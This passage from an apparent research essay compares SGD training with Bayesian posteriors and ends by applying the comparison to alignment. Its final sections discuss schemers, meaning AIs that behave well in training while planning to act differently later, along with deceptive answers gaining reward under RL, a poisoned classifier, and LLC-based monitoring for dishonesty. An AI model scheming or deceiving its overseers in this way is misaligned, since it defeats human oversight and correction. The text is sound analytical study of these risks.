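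Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, argue that deep networks train out of equilibrium in this way. They found that the rank of the covariance matrix of minibatch gradients can be as low as 1% of its dimension, so the noise is absent from nearly all directions. They conclude that the most likely paths of SGD then converge to limit cycles instead of resembling Brownian motion around a critical point. They also prove that SGD minimises an average potential together with an entropy term, as approximate Bayesian inference does, but that this potential is generally not the training loss.

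For the equilibrium account, this means that a stationary distribution need not be a tempered posterior for the loss that the engineer chose. Hennick and De Baerdemacker avoid the problem in their theory of slow diffusion by treating the noise as equal in all directions, which rules out circulation. A circulating process and a reversible one can have exactly the same final distribution, so detecting circulation requires following individual runs over time.

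## Whether training forgets its starting point

The conditioning account requires that the initial weights still influence the network after training. Under the equilibrium account, training erases that influence, so the prior must come from something other than the initial weights, usually weight decay.

### Weight decay as the prior

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, describe Langevin training with weight decay of strength γ and Gaussian noise of strength T. One step is

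w ← w − η(∇Lₙ(w) + γw) + √(2Tη) ξ

where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian for each weight. For a single weight and very small steps, the net flow of probability past the point w is

−(Lₙ′(w) + γw) p(w) − T p′(w)

The gradient and the decay produce the first part, and the noise produces the second by spreading runs from crowded places to emptier ones. At equilibrium the flow is zero, so p′/p = −(Lₙ′ + γw)/T. Integrating gives

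p(w) ∝ exp(−Lₙ(w)/T) · exp(−γw²/(2T))

The first factor is a tempered likelihood with β = 1/(nT), so the ordinary posterior requires T = 1/n. The second is a Gaussian prior with variance T/γ. With 10,000 examples, T = 0.0001 and γ = 0.0001 give the ordinary posterior with a prior variance of 1. The result does not depend on the variance of the initial weights.

Weight decay acts as a prior only in directions where noise counteracts it. In the model that outputs w₁ + w₂ and is trained to output 2, minibatch noise never changes the difference w₁ − w₂. Weight decay therefore shrinks the difference to zero, and every run ends near (1, 1) regardless of where it started. These runs do not sample the posterior, in which the difference has variance 2T/γ, so independence from the starting point is not enough to establish the equilibrium account.

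### Long training and weak noise

Mathematical results about training often let the training time go to infinity or the noise go to zero, and the order matters. Suppose we keep the prior variance T/γ fixed at s² while changing T. Along a direction that doesn't affect the loss, Langevin training from a starting variance of σ₀² has variance

σ₀² e^(−2Tt/s²) + s² (1 − e^(−2Tt/s²))

after time t, where t is the number of steps times η. If t goes to infinity first, the variance is s², as the equilibrium account says. If T goes to zero first, it is σ₀², as the conditioning account says. Both limits leave the weights on the set of solutions, so a perfect fit to the data cannot tell us which one applies. They also give the same answer if the engineer happens to choose σ₀² = s².

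Barriers make the difference much larger. Suppose a region A has a penalised loss 0.01 higher than a region B of the same shape, with a barrier 0.1 above A between them. At T = 0.01, B is e, or about 2.7, times as probable as A at equilibrium, and the time to escape from A is proportional to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At T = 0.005, B is 7.4 times as probable, but the escape time is proportional to e²⁰, or about 485 million. Weaker noise thus makes B more probable at equilibrium, but makes a run that starts in A much less likely to reach B.

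### What very long runs remember

Different seeds usually produce different networks, but this alone is not evidence that the outcome depends on the starting point, since independent samples from an equilibrium distribution also differ. Testing for this dependence requires comparing the variation between runs with the variation within a single long run. If the runs no longer depend on where they started, the two should be about equal.

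Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report the longest runs of this kind in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the weights a random momentum, simulates their motion over the loss surface, then accepts or rejects the new position so that the long-run distribution is exactly the posterior. They ran three chains from different starting points on 512 specialised processors, using a 20-layer image classifier and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each sample took 70,248 gradient evaluations on the full data, so one chain of 290 samples, including 50 discarded at the start, took about as much computation as 20 million epochs of SGD.

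R̂ measures how much the chains still depend on where they started. It is close to 1 when pooling several chains adds little variation to what a single chain already has. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images and for 98% of those in a second experiment on film reviews, but it was very large for some individual weights. The chains' predictions therefore mostly no longer depended on their starting points, but the arrangement of their weights still did.

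For a fixed amount of computation, running two or three chains also gave only slightly better predictions than running one. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that barriers do little to obstruct HMC, and that connected regions of the posterior contain networks with quite different predictions. This removes one reason to expect SGD to get trapped. But their chains ran at temperature 1, and the same barriers would be harder to cross with weaker noise.

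*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyses the same samples on less familiar inputs. All three chains predict the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% under some kinds of corruption. Artificial chains, made by resampling the first chain, agree on more than 94% of images in every case. Resampling treats successive samples as independent, so it may understate how much a single chain varies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that each chain explored only part of the posterior.

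If a network still shows traces of its starting point after 20 million epochs of HMC, it will probably show more after a few hundred epochs of SGD. The comparison is rough because HMC's steps were tiny and SGD's are much larger.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested whether sampling destroys a useful bias that SGD inherits from its initial weights. They trained a network with SGD until it converged, sampled with a minibatch Langevin method for 500 epochs, and then returned to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy. This could mean that the useful bias doesn't come from the initial weights, or that 500 epochs were too few to erase it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and a better test would check whether the network had returned to the same function.

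### Grokking as a change of basin

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts badly on new data for a long time, then abruptly improves. It has evidently left its first solution, which therefore does not determine where training ends.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) interpret grokking as a move between two basins with nearly zero training loss, from one whose solutions memorise the training data to one whose solutions generalise. They explicitly avoid equating training time with sample size. Because the data set stays fixed, they use the learning coefficient λ to study which basin has the higher posterior probability, and treat the timing of the move as a separate question about the optimiser.

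The main experiment trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, which square their inputs, to add numbers modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while test accuracy climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate used only training data, so it gave information about generalisation that training accuracy did not.

Cullen and colleagues' formulas support this interpretation less well than their measurements do. For p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden units, the memorising solution's λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, or between about 2,800 and 27,100. The formula for a generic generalising solution, ½K(3p − 1), gives about 80,900, which would make the generalising basin the more complex one. They note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units, so that a smaller number replaces K, but that number would have to be below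 about 340 to reverse the order. The memorising formula also treats the first layer as frozen, whereas the measured LLC lets every weight move, so the two formulas do not describe quite the same quantity.

If the generalising basin has the lower λ and both basins have the same training loss, the leading terms of the free energy never favour the memorising basin. Grokking would then raise the same difficulty for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis as the falling LLC in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model.

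Grokking is also weak evidence of equilibrium. At equilibrium, runs would sometimes return to the memorising basin, as often as they left it. Weight decay could also produce a one-way move without any noise, by pulling the network towards a solution with smaller weights. After test accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the sum of the curvatures began to rise. Cullen and colleagues attribute this to weight decay. The drift caused by label noise does not explain the rise, because it lowers the sum of the curvatures. They describe their work as an account of which basin is preferred, and say that a complete theory connecting that account to SGD is still missing.

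### One pass or many

When training uses each example only once, instead of repeating a fixed data set, the number of examples n grows with the training time t, so the posterior that the run would have to match keeps narrowing.

In the quadratic model, each step of SGD along a direction with curvature h multiplies the influence of the initial weight and of every earlier batch by 1 − ηh. In a single-pass run, the first data therefore lose influence at the same rate as the initial weight. With a learning rate η of 0.001, batches of 10 and h = 1, an example loses about 63% of its influence after another 10,000 examples. The posterior, by contrast, gives every example equal weight, regardless of when it arrived. When a run repeats its data, the examples regain their influence, but the initial weight does not.

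If the initial variance is 1 and the gradient noise has the same covariance as the curvature, the variance of single-pass SGD stays more than twice the posterior's once the posterior's variance has fallen below half its initial value. This holds for every curvature h, since a lower curvature slows both processes equally. With repeated passes over a fixed data set, SGD's variance instead falls below the posterior's in shallow directions if training runs long enough. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to 1/(ht) would weight all examples about equally, but no single schedule can do this for every h.

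The easiest way to test a prediction about sample size is to vary the sample size. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) do this for a small attention network that must output the token before each position. They calculate the posterior over attention patterns and find the most probable pattern at each data size, but treat whether an optimiser reaches it as a separate question. For standard (softmax) attention, the most probable pattern jumps at about 300 training sequences from attending to everything to attending mainly to the previous token. They confirmed this transition with both Bayesian sampling and Adam training. This is better evidence about the effect of sample size than a drop in loss during a single run, because each network trains on a fixed amount of data.

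### A floor set by noise or by time

SGD with a constant learning rate and batch size eventually stops improving at a noise floor, because its own noise hides any smaller gains. Two settings of the weights whose losses differ by less than this floor are practically equivalent for optimisation. A region with slight curvature may therefore behave as if singular, and the arguments of singular learning theory might apply as soon as training reaches the floor, long before a true minimum.

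This works well for Langevin noise. The earlier example K(w) = w⁴ + 0.001w² has λ = 1/2, but the square term matters only when the excess loss is around a millionth or less. At T = 0.0001, Langevin dynamics spends nearly all its time at higher losses, where the w⁴ term dominates, so it behaves as if λ were 1/4. More data would not change this unless T also fell, because the effective sample size is 1/T, here 10,000.

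The argument needs correcting for SGD, because in the quadratic model with noise proportional to the curvature, SGD eventually settles as precisely in shallow directions as in steep ones. The constraint is therefore training time. After t steps at learning rate η, the weights still have more than a third of their initial variance in directions with curvature below about 1/(2ηt). At a learning rate of 0.001, this threshold is 0.05 after 10,000 steps and 0.005 after 100,000. Nearly flat directions may therefore look singular in practice, but mainly because training ends before their slight curvature has had much effect. The initial weights still matter in those directions, which favours conditioning over equilibrium.

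### What stood in for the posterior

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a large network, so every comparison uses a substitute. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which is exact for squared loss and infinite width but can miss feature learning at finite width. Göring and colleagues, who include Mingard and Louis, trained networks of 512 hidden units with Langevin noise on a parity task, in which only a few of the inputs matter. Above a critical amount of data, the networks abruptly aligned with the relevant inputs, and their error fell rapidly. The infinite-width theory predicts only a smooth improvement, because its hidden weights keep their prior distribution. Where networks learn features, agreement with the Gaussian process therefore does not establish agreement with the finite network's posterior.

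SGLD works at finite width, but its samples may resemble SGD solutions more than posterior samples. Izmailov and colleagues compared several methods with HMC on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of images for which each method's most likely class matched HMC's. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it shows roughly the highest agreement to expect.

| Method | Test accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Agreement on corrupted images |
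|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 80.9% |

The fairest comparison with the posterior average is the average of 50 SGD networks, which approximates the average prediction of the endpoint distribution. Its agreement with HMC is only 2.5 points below HMC's agreement with itself on ordinary images, and nearly 7 points below on corrupted images. A single SGD network agrees with HMC less, but a single posterior sample might too. These figures depend on the prior, since HMC used a variance of 1/5 for every weight, while engineers usually vary the initial variance from layer to layer.

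SGLD was no closer to HMC than the average of ordinary SGD runs was. Under individual kinds of corruption, SGLD also behaved more like the SGD average than like HMC. When SGD and SGLD agree, as in the two-moons test, it may therefore be partly because both are minibatch methods.

### When colder posteriors predict better

Wenzel and colleagues found that the ordinary posterior can make worse predictions than a single network trained with SGD. They sampled from exp(−U/T), where U is the total loss minus the log prior, so T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior and a lower T gives a "cold" posterior. On CIFAR-10, predictions improved markedly when T was below 1/10, and even T = 0.0001 beat both T = 1 and SGD. Sampling at T = 0.0001 is equivalent to counting every image 10,000 times and dividing the prior variance by 10,000. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

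Comparing the posterior average with individual SGD runs helps test whether SGD samples from the posterior. Because the negative logarithm is convex, averaging the predictions of several networks never gives a higher cross-entropy than the average of their individual cross-entropies. If SGD runs were samples from the ordinary posterior, the posterior average would therefore do at least as well as a typical run. If it does worse, either SGD samples from some other distribution or the sampler used to estimate the posterior average is inaccurate.

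Several checks made a sampling error less likely. On artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, the sampler agreed with HMC, and T = 1 was best, as expected. Changing the batch size or varying the prior variance from 0.001 to 10 did not remove the effect on real data. The effect was stronger in deeper and wider networks. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, because a typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes, but they did not claim to have found the whole cause.

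Izmailov and colleagues later traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. The effect disappeared when they turned off augmentation in Wenzel and colleagues' code. One explanation is that altered copies provide additional evidence, so counting each original image only once gives the data too little weight. Without augmentation, HMC at T = 1 predicted better than SGD on both images and film reviews.

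Augmentation doesn't obviously explain the cold posterior effect on the film reviews, where the original model already had a proper likelihood. The two studies used different samplers and prior variances for the reviews, and either difference could matter. HMC was also less accurate than the average of 50 SGD networks on corrupted images, and lowering its temperature helped. The cold posterior effect therefore no longer rules out a match between SGD and the ordinary posterior in general, but it shows how much a comparison can depend on the choice of likelihood.

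A cold posterior of this kind also differs from conditioning on a perfect fit. As T goes to zero, it narrows the prior as well as the likelihood and concentrates on the solutions with the highest posterior density, whereas conditioning preserves the prior's spread across the whole set of solutions.

### Sampling near one solution

Experiments that measure the LLC have a less demanding sampling task, because the sampler only has to explore the neighbourhood of one checkpoint, but even this has no general guarantee of success. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that convergence proofs for SGLD typically assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the weights. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that.

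Gradient descent on the loss w⁴ can diverge because the gradient, 4w³, grows faster than linearly. With a step size of 0.01, a step from w = 8 lands at about −12.5, and the next two land at about 65 and −11,000. Noise will eventually push a long run far enough from the minimum to diverge in this way. Degeneracy alone does not cause this, since the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² has a flat direction but its gradient grows only linearly. The problem arises when products of weights create both the degeneracy and the steep rise in loss around it, as they do in deep networks.

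Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where the exact local learning coefficient (LLC) is known. Every sampler gave accurate average estimates at some step size, but many runs of plain stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. Versions that adapt the step size for each weight, as RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions by LLC more reliably. Plain SGLD also underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions but estimated it accurately at more typical ones, which is a problem for studies that compare the two.

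It is not yet known why local sampling works as well as it does. Its success supports using the local learning coefficient to compare checkpoints, but it cannot show whether training forgets its starting point, because the sampler includes a Gaussian term to keep samples near the checkpoint.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The most direct experiment, suggested in the first section, is to train two groups of networks that differ only in the variance of their initial weights, with the same weight decay, and see whether they learn the same functions. The runs must be long because weight decay closes the gap between the two variances slowly. Along a flat direction, it multiplies the gap by e^(−2ηγt) after t steps. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0005, 37% of the gap remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. A difference in the learned functions that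 persists well beyond that point would suggest that the groups are in separate basins.

The network's prior over functions must also depend on the scale of the weights. The prior of Peleg and Hein's ReLU classifiers did not, so both accounts predicted the same accuracy at either scale. They observed a large change in accuracy, which counts against conditioning and means that their runs had not reached equilibrium.

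One could also double the weight decay while keeping the initialisation fixed. At a Langevin equilibrium this halves the prior variance, so the endpoints should change to match the new posterior. If they only move towards smaller weights and lose their spread, weight decay is acting as a penalty without the noise that would make it a prior.

A branching experiment would measure how much training depends on earlier weights, without approximating the posterior. It would train several networks from different seeds, copy each one partway through, and continue the copies with different batch orders. If copies of the same network remain more alike than networks from different seeds, training still depends on the weights at the branching point. Repeating the comparison at later branching points would show how quickly this dependence fades. Testing on both familiar and corrupted inputs would show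 whether it lasts longer on the corrupted ones, as the HMC chains suggest.

Lavie and colleagues' copying task could be used to test whether a network's training history affects its solution near a transition. One could train a network on 200 sequences and gradually add more until there are 400, then start another at 400 and gradually remove sequences. If both networks stayed at equilibrium, they would switch attention patterns at the same data size, near 300. If the switch happens at a larger size when sequences are added than when they are removed, the network's solution depends on its history as well as its current data.

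## What alignment arguments can take from the comparison

If a network's solution depends on its training history, researchers cannot predict the network's behavior from the posterior alone. This matters more for AI alignment arguments that require SGD to favor the same solutions as the posterior than for those that use the posterior only to measure an already trained network.

### Solutions simpler than the intended one

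Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that alignment requires understanding how training data shape a network's internal structure. Developers now use instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of tasks done well, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it towards answers that people prefer. Both methods change the data and rely on training to produce the right internal structure, but different structures can fit the same data and behave differently on other inputs. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, defends the emphasis on data by noting that one architecture produces very different models when trained on different data sets, while different architectures often learn similar representations from the same data.

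The Bayesian part of the argument compares an intended solution with a simpler, misaligned one. Suppose the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that it alone minimises the loss. Let Δℓ be its advantage in average loss and Δλ the amount by which its learning coefficient is higher. By the earlier crossover rule, which assumes that the constants cancel, the posterior prefers the simpler solution as long as

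n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

For example, suppose a shortcut matches the intended behaviour except in one case in a million, where its loss is higher by 5, and its λ is lower by 100. The posterior favours the shortcut until there are about 400 million examples. If developers make those cases a thousand times more common, the posterior switches to the intended behaviour at about 250,000 examples. Either way, the switch takes only a few hundred of those cases, so the choice of data can matter far more than the quantity.

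So far this concerns only the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable weights. They hypothesise that SGD's preference among solutions at step t changes as the posterior's does for some sample size n that grows with t. Their evidence is the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers approached ridge regression before memorising. This supports the predicted order, from simple to complex. But the simpler solution in that experiment was the one that worked on new tasks, and the experiment did not test whether misaligned solutions are simpler.

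To support that premise, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that human values involve many special rules and moral distinctions, and that a heuristic could satisfy most of the training data with fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, but they do not measure the LLC of an aligned and a misaligned solution. Intuitions about simplicity may also mislead, because λ does not measure length. Murfet told Filan that the posterior can favour instructions that tolerate errors over ones that are merely short.

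A simplified version of his example uses a computer program whose symbols are each misread with a small probability ε. If one misreading spoils the output, the output error is proportional to ε. When outputs already contain some noise, the excess loss is proportional to ε², so each symbol adds ½ to λ. If the program fails only after two misreadings, the excess loss is proportional to ε⁴ and each symbol adds ¼. A fragile program of 10 symbols then has λ = 5, while an error-tolerant one of 15 symbols has λ = 3.75, so the posterior gives more weight to the longer program. Murfet speculated that agents trained by reinforcement learning might similarly tend to make their environment safe for their own mistakes. It is unclear whether this tendency would help or harm alignment.

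The argument requires SGD and the posterior to go through the same stages and to switch from the shortcut to the intended solution at roughly the same time. A mismatch late in training could change the conclusion. If SGD gets stuck at the shortcut after the posterior has moved to the intended solution, more data of the same kind may not help, and the problem is worse than the Bayesian calculation implies. The problem is smaller if SGD leaves the shortcut before the posterior does.

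This argument does not cover a model that behaves exactly as intended throughout training while planning to act differently later. Its loss equals that of an aligned model, so the intended solution is not the only minimum and Δℓ is zero. The odds then favor whichever kind of solution occupies more of weight space, which is the one with the lower λ. With a billion examples, a difference of 1 in λ changes those odds by a factor of a billion, and more data increases the factor.

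### Counting functions and weighing volume

Some researchers use a counting argument to claim that training is more likely to produce a "schemer", an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims in order to pursue its own later, than an AI with the goals its developers want. They reason that many goals could motivate such pretence, whereas few goals are the ones developers want. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, take this argument from a report by Joe Carlsmith and respond that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise.

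Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function chosen uniformly from all those that fit the training problems would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 attempts, yet the real network generalised. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD is nothing like uniform sampling from functions. They reject the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

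Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments himself, replied that he had meant to count the ways of implementing functions, not the functions themselves. A simple function has many implementations, because the parts it does not use can take any value, so this kind of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise. He would have been happy to count settings of a network's weights, but thought that nobody understood weight space well enough.

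Counting functions and weighing them by volume can give opposite answers. Suppose a million misaligned functions and one aligned function fit the data. Counting favours misalignment by a million to one. Weighing by volume uses each function's prior probability, P(f). If P(f) is 10⁻⁴ for the aligned function and 10⁻¹² for each misaligned one, the aligned function is 100 times as probable as all the others together. If P(f) is 10⁻⁸ for each misaligned function, misalignment is 100 times as probable. Comparing the two classes therefore requires the total volume of each, not just the number of functions or the simplicity of one of them.

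The dispute over counting arguments has continued. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern as one in which we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. This is difficult to apply to neural networks because one has to show that training samples from that space with the assumed probabilities.

The counting argument for scheming can at least be stated in terms of volume. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post observed that a short specification leaves spare bits, and that a schemer's goal could be whatever those bits contain. In a network, the weights encoding such a goal would be free directions, because changing them would not affect behaviour in training. Suppose an aligned network must fix k directions to specify its goal, while a schemer leaves those free but must fix s others for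 planning and concealment. If each fixed direction adds ½ to λ, the schemer's λ is higher by (s − k)/2. With a billion examples, each unit of difference between s and k changes the odds between the two networks by a factor of about 32,000.

The values of k and s are unknown, and Belrose and Pope would object to the whole division. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour, and argue that a separate store for goals would be inefficient because the network would have to keep information that its current goal does not need. If they are right, there may be no well-defined k to estimate.

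In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) try to measure volume directly. They move in random directions from a trained network's weights until its predictions have changed by an average of 0.01 nats. They use these distances to estimate the probability that random initial weights would fall in the surrounding region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000. A 0.1% error in that exponent would change the probability by 360,000 orders of magnitude, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know how accurate their estimates are.

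They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit its data while doing badly on other images. The poisoned network ended in a smaller region, as the volume view predicts, but its region was larger for roughly the first 30,000 steps. The measurement covers only the region around a single network, so misaligned networks might each occupy a small region and still have the larger total volume if there are enough of them.

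Scherlis and Belrose think real networks are probably not samples from the posterior. They favour a weaker hypothesis, that SGD ends up in each region in proportion to the region's prior probability, even if it distributes the weights wrongly inside the region. That would be enough for a volume argument, which needs agreement over functions and not over final weights. The match Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and Bayesian sampling, typically within a factor of ten for frequent functions, would be good enough if one class had a million times the volume of the other, but useless if the two were nearly equal. They also distinguished functions by their labels on ordinary test images, whereas a schemer and an aligned model differ on inputs where the schemer sees an opportunity.

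Even if volumes give the probability of the first solution that training finds, they may not give the probability of the last one. Long training could move networks along valleys to different functions, as label noise did in Li and colleagues' linear model. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour after training, which is much closer to the quantity a volume argument needs.

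The failure of uniform counting does not justify a figure as low as 0.1%. A schemer would pass the ordinary tests that show networks generalising, so success on those tests is weak evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope also argue that training favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This claim about the bias of training needs its own evidence. Another commenter cited a game-playing agent that had learned to run right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. The result is encouraging where developers can include training cases that distinguish the intended goal from the alternatives, but a model that can tell it is being trained would behave well in those cases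 too.

### Monitoring training with the LLC

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research agenda that would use the theory for measurement. In *Learning Theory*, the institute asks whether LLCs measured during pretraining or fine-tuning can predict abrupt changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. It also asks whether such quantities take little enough compute to track at scale, and whether developers could intervene in time.

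Using the LLC to detect a change as it happens requires changes in the LLC to coincide with changes in behaviour. SGD does not have to match the posterior over functions or final weights, because the LLC describes the surroundings of whatever checkpoint training has reached. Predicting a change is harder, since the posterior's next transition would have to show where SGD will go. In Chen and colleagues' toy model, the posterior moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, but they never saw SGD make the same move.

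The LLC is a single number, so it can show that a model has changed without showing what changed. It is also computed from the loss on a particular data set, so a behaviour that appears only on other inputs can affect it only through the internal structure that supports the behaviour. The poisoned classifier is some evidence that such an effect can be detected, because its volume was smaller even when measured on clean training images, where it behaved just like the ordinary network. However, Scherlis and Belrose measured volume instead of the LLC, and they had an ordinary network for comparison. They mention detecting scheming only as a hope.

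Drift in the LLC late in training would cause false alarms. In Elliott and colleagues' maze, the LLC fell while the policy barely changed. A convincing test would set an alarm threshold on one group of training runs and apply it unchanged to another, in which some models are known to become dishonest. Researchers could then count the missed changes and false alarms, and check whether the LLC does better than the training loss alone.

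### Current large models

Developers train large language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam and then with reinforcement learning. AISI's open questions include the role of minibatch noise, the effects of momentum and how the optimiser influences helpful or deceptive behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose suggest, but did not test, that adaptive methods may weaken the bias towards large volumes. These methods partly correct for how strongly each weight affects the output, which could remove some of the advantage that simple functions get from occupying more of weight space.

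Reinforcement learning usually starts from one pretrained checkpoint, so there is no broad distribution of initial weights to serve as a prior. A volume calculated from random initial weights may help describe pretraining, but it does not give the probability of what later training does to that checkpoint. The data are also no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution, because the model's actions determine what it sees next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that any adequate theory must account for this, and AISI asks how the stages of training would then appear.

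Belrose and Pope note that reinforcement learning has a Bayesian interpretation of its own when it includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, r(y) its reward and τ the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

Suppose a deceptive answer starts with a probability of 1% and earns 1 more unit of reward than the honest alternative. With τ = 0.2, its probability rises to about 60%. The new distribution is a posterior over answers, with the reward as evidence. It does not specify which weights will produce those answers or how those weights will behave on other questions, so it cannot supply the missing link between SGD and a posterior over weights.

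Mingard, Chen, Carroll and their colleagues experimented on small models trained on fixed tasks, so their results cannot settle these matters. They did not test whether the posterior predicts the probabilities of different behaviours, or the order in which they appear, in a large model after reinforcement learning.

### Whether to rely on the analogy now

The case for using the Bayesian theory now is that it gives definite predictions, while no comparable theory of SGD exists. Hoogland describes the method as replacing SGD with an idealised Bayesian learner and then testing the predictions on networks trained with SGD, and acknowledges that this leaves a gap. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the situation to steam power, where engineers built useful engines by trial and error but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures and temperatures made accidents more serious. Waiting for a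 complete theory of training could similarly leave researchers with no theory when they most need one.

But the analogy is least reliable where alignment arguments rely on it most. Those arguments concern rare behaviour on unfamiliar inputs after long training, whereas the best agreement between SGD and the posterior comes from ordinary test images and networks that had only just fitted their data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also discuss the views that empirical methods may be enough and that the understanding they want may be out of reach. Murfet told Filan that researchers are "quite in the dark" about SGD's inductive biases. He thought the worrying arguments were a reasonable motive for experiments, but that some people had become too alarmed by them.

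On present evidence, the theory is a reasonable guide to which experiments to run. A developer could use it to choose training cases that separate a shortcut from the intended behaviour, and would lose little if its prediction were wrong. Using the theory to estimate the probability of scheming, or declaring a model safe because its LLC looks normal, would require SGD to match Bayesian inference in ways these experiments have not yet shown.
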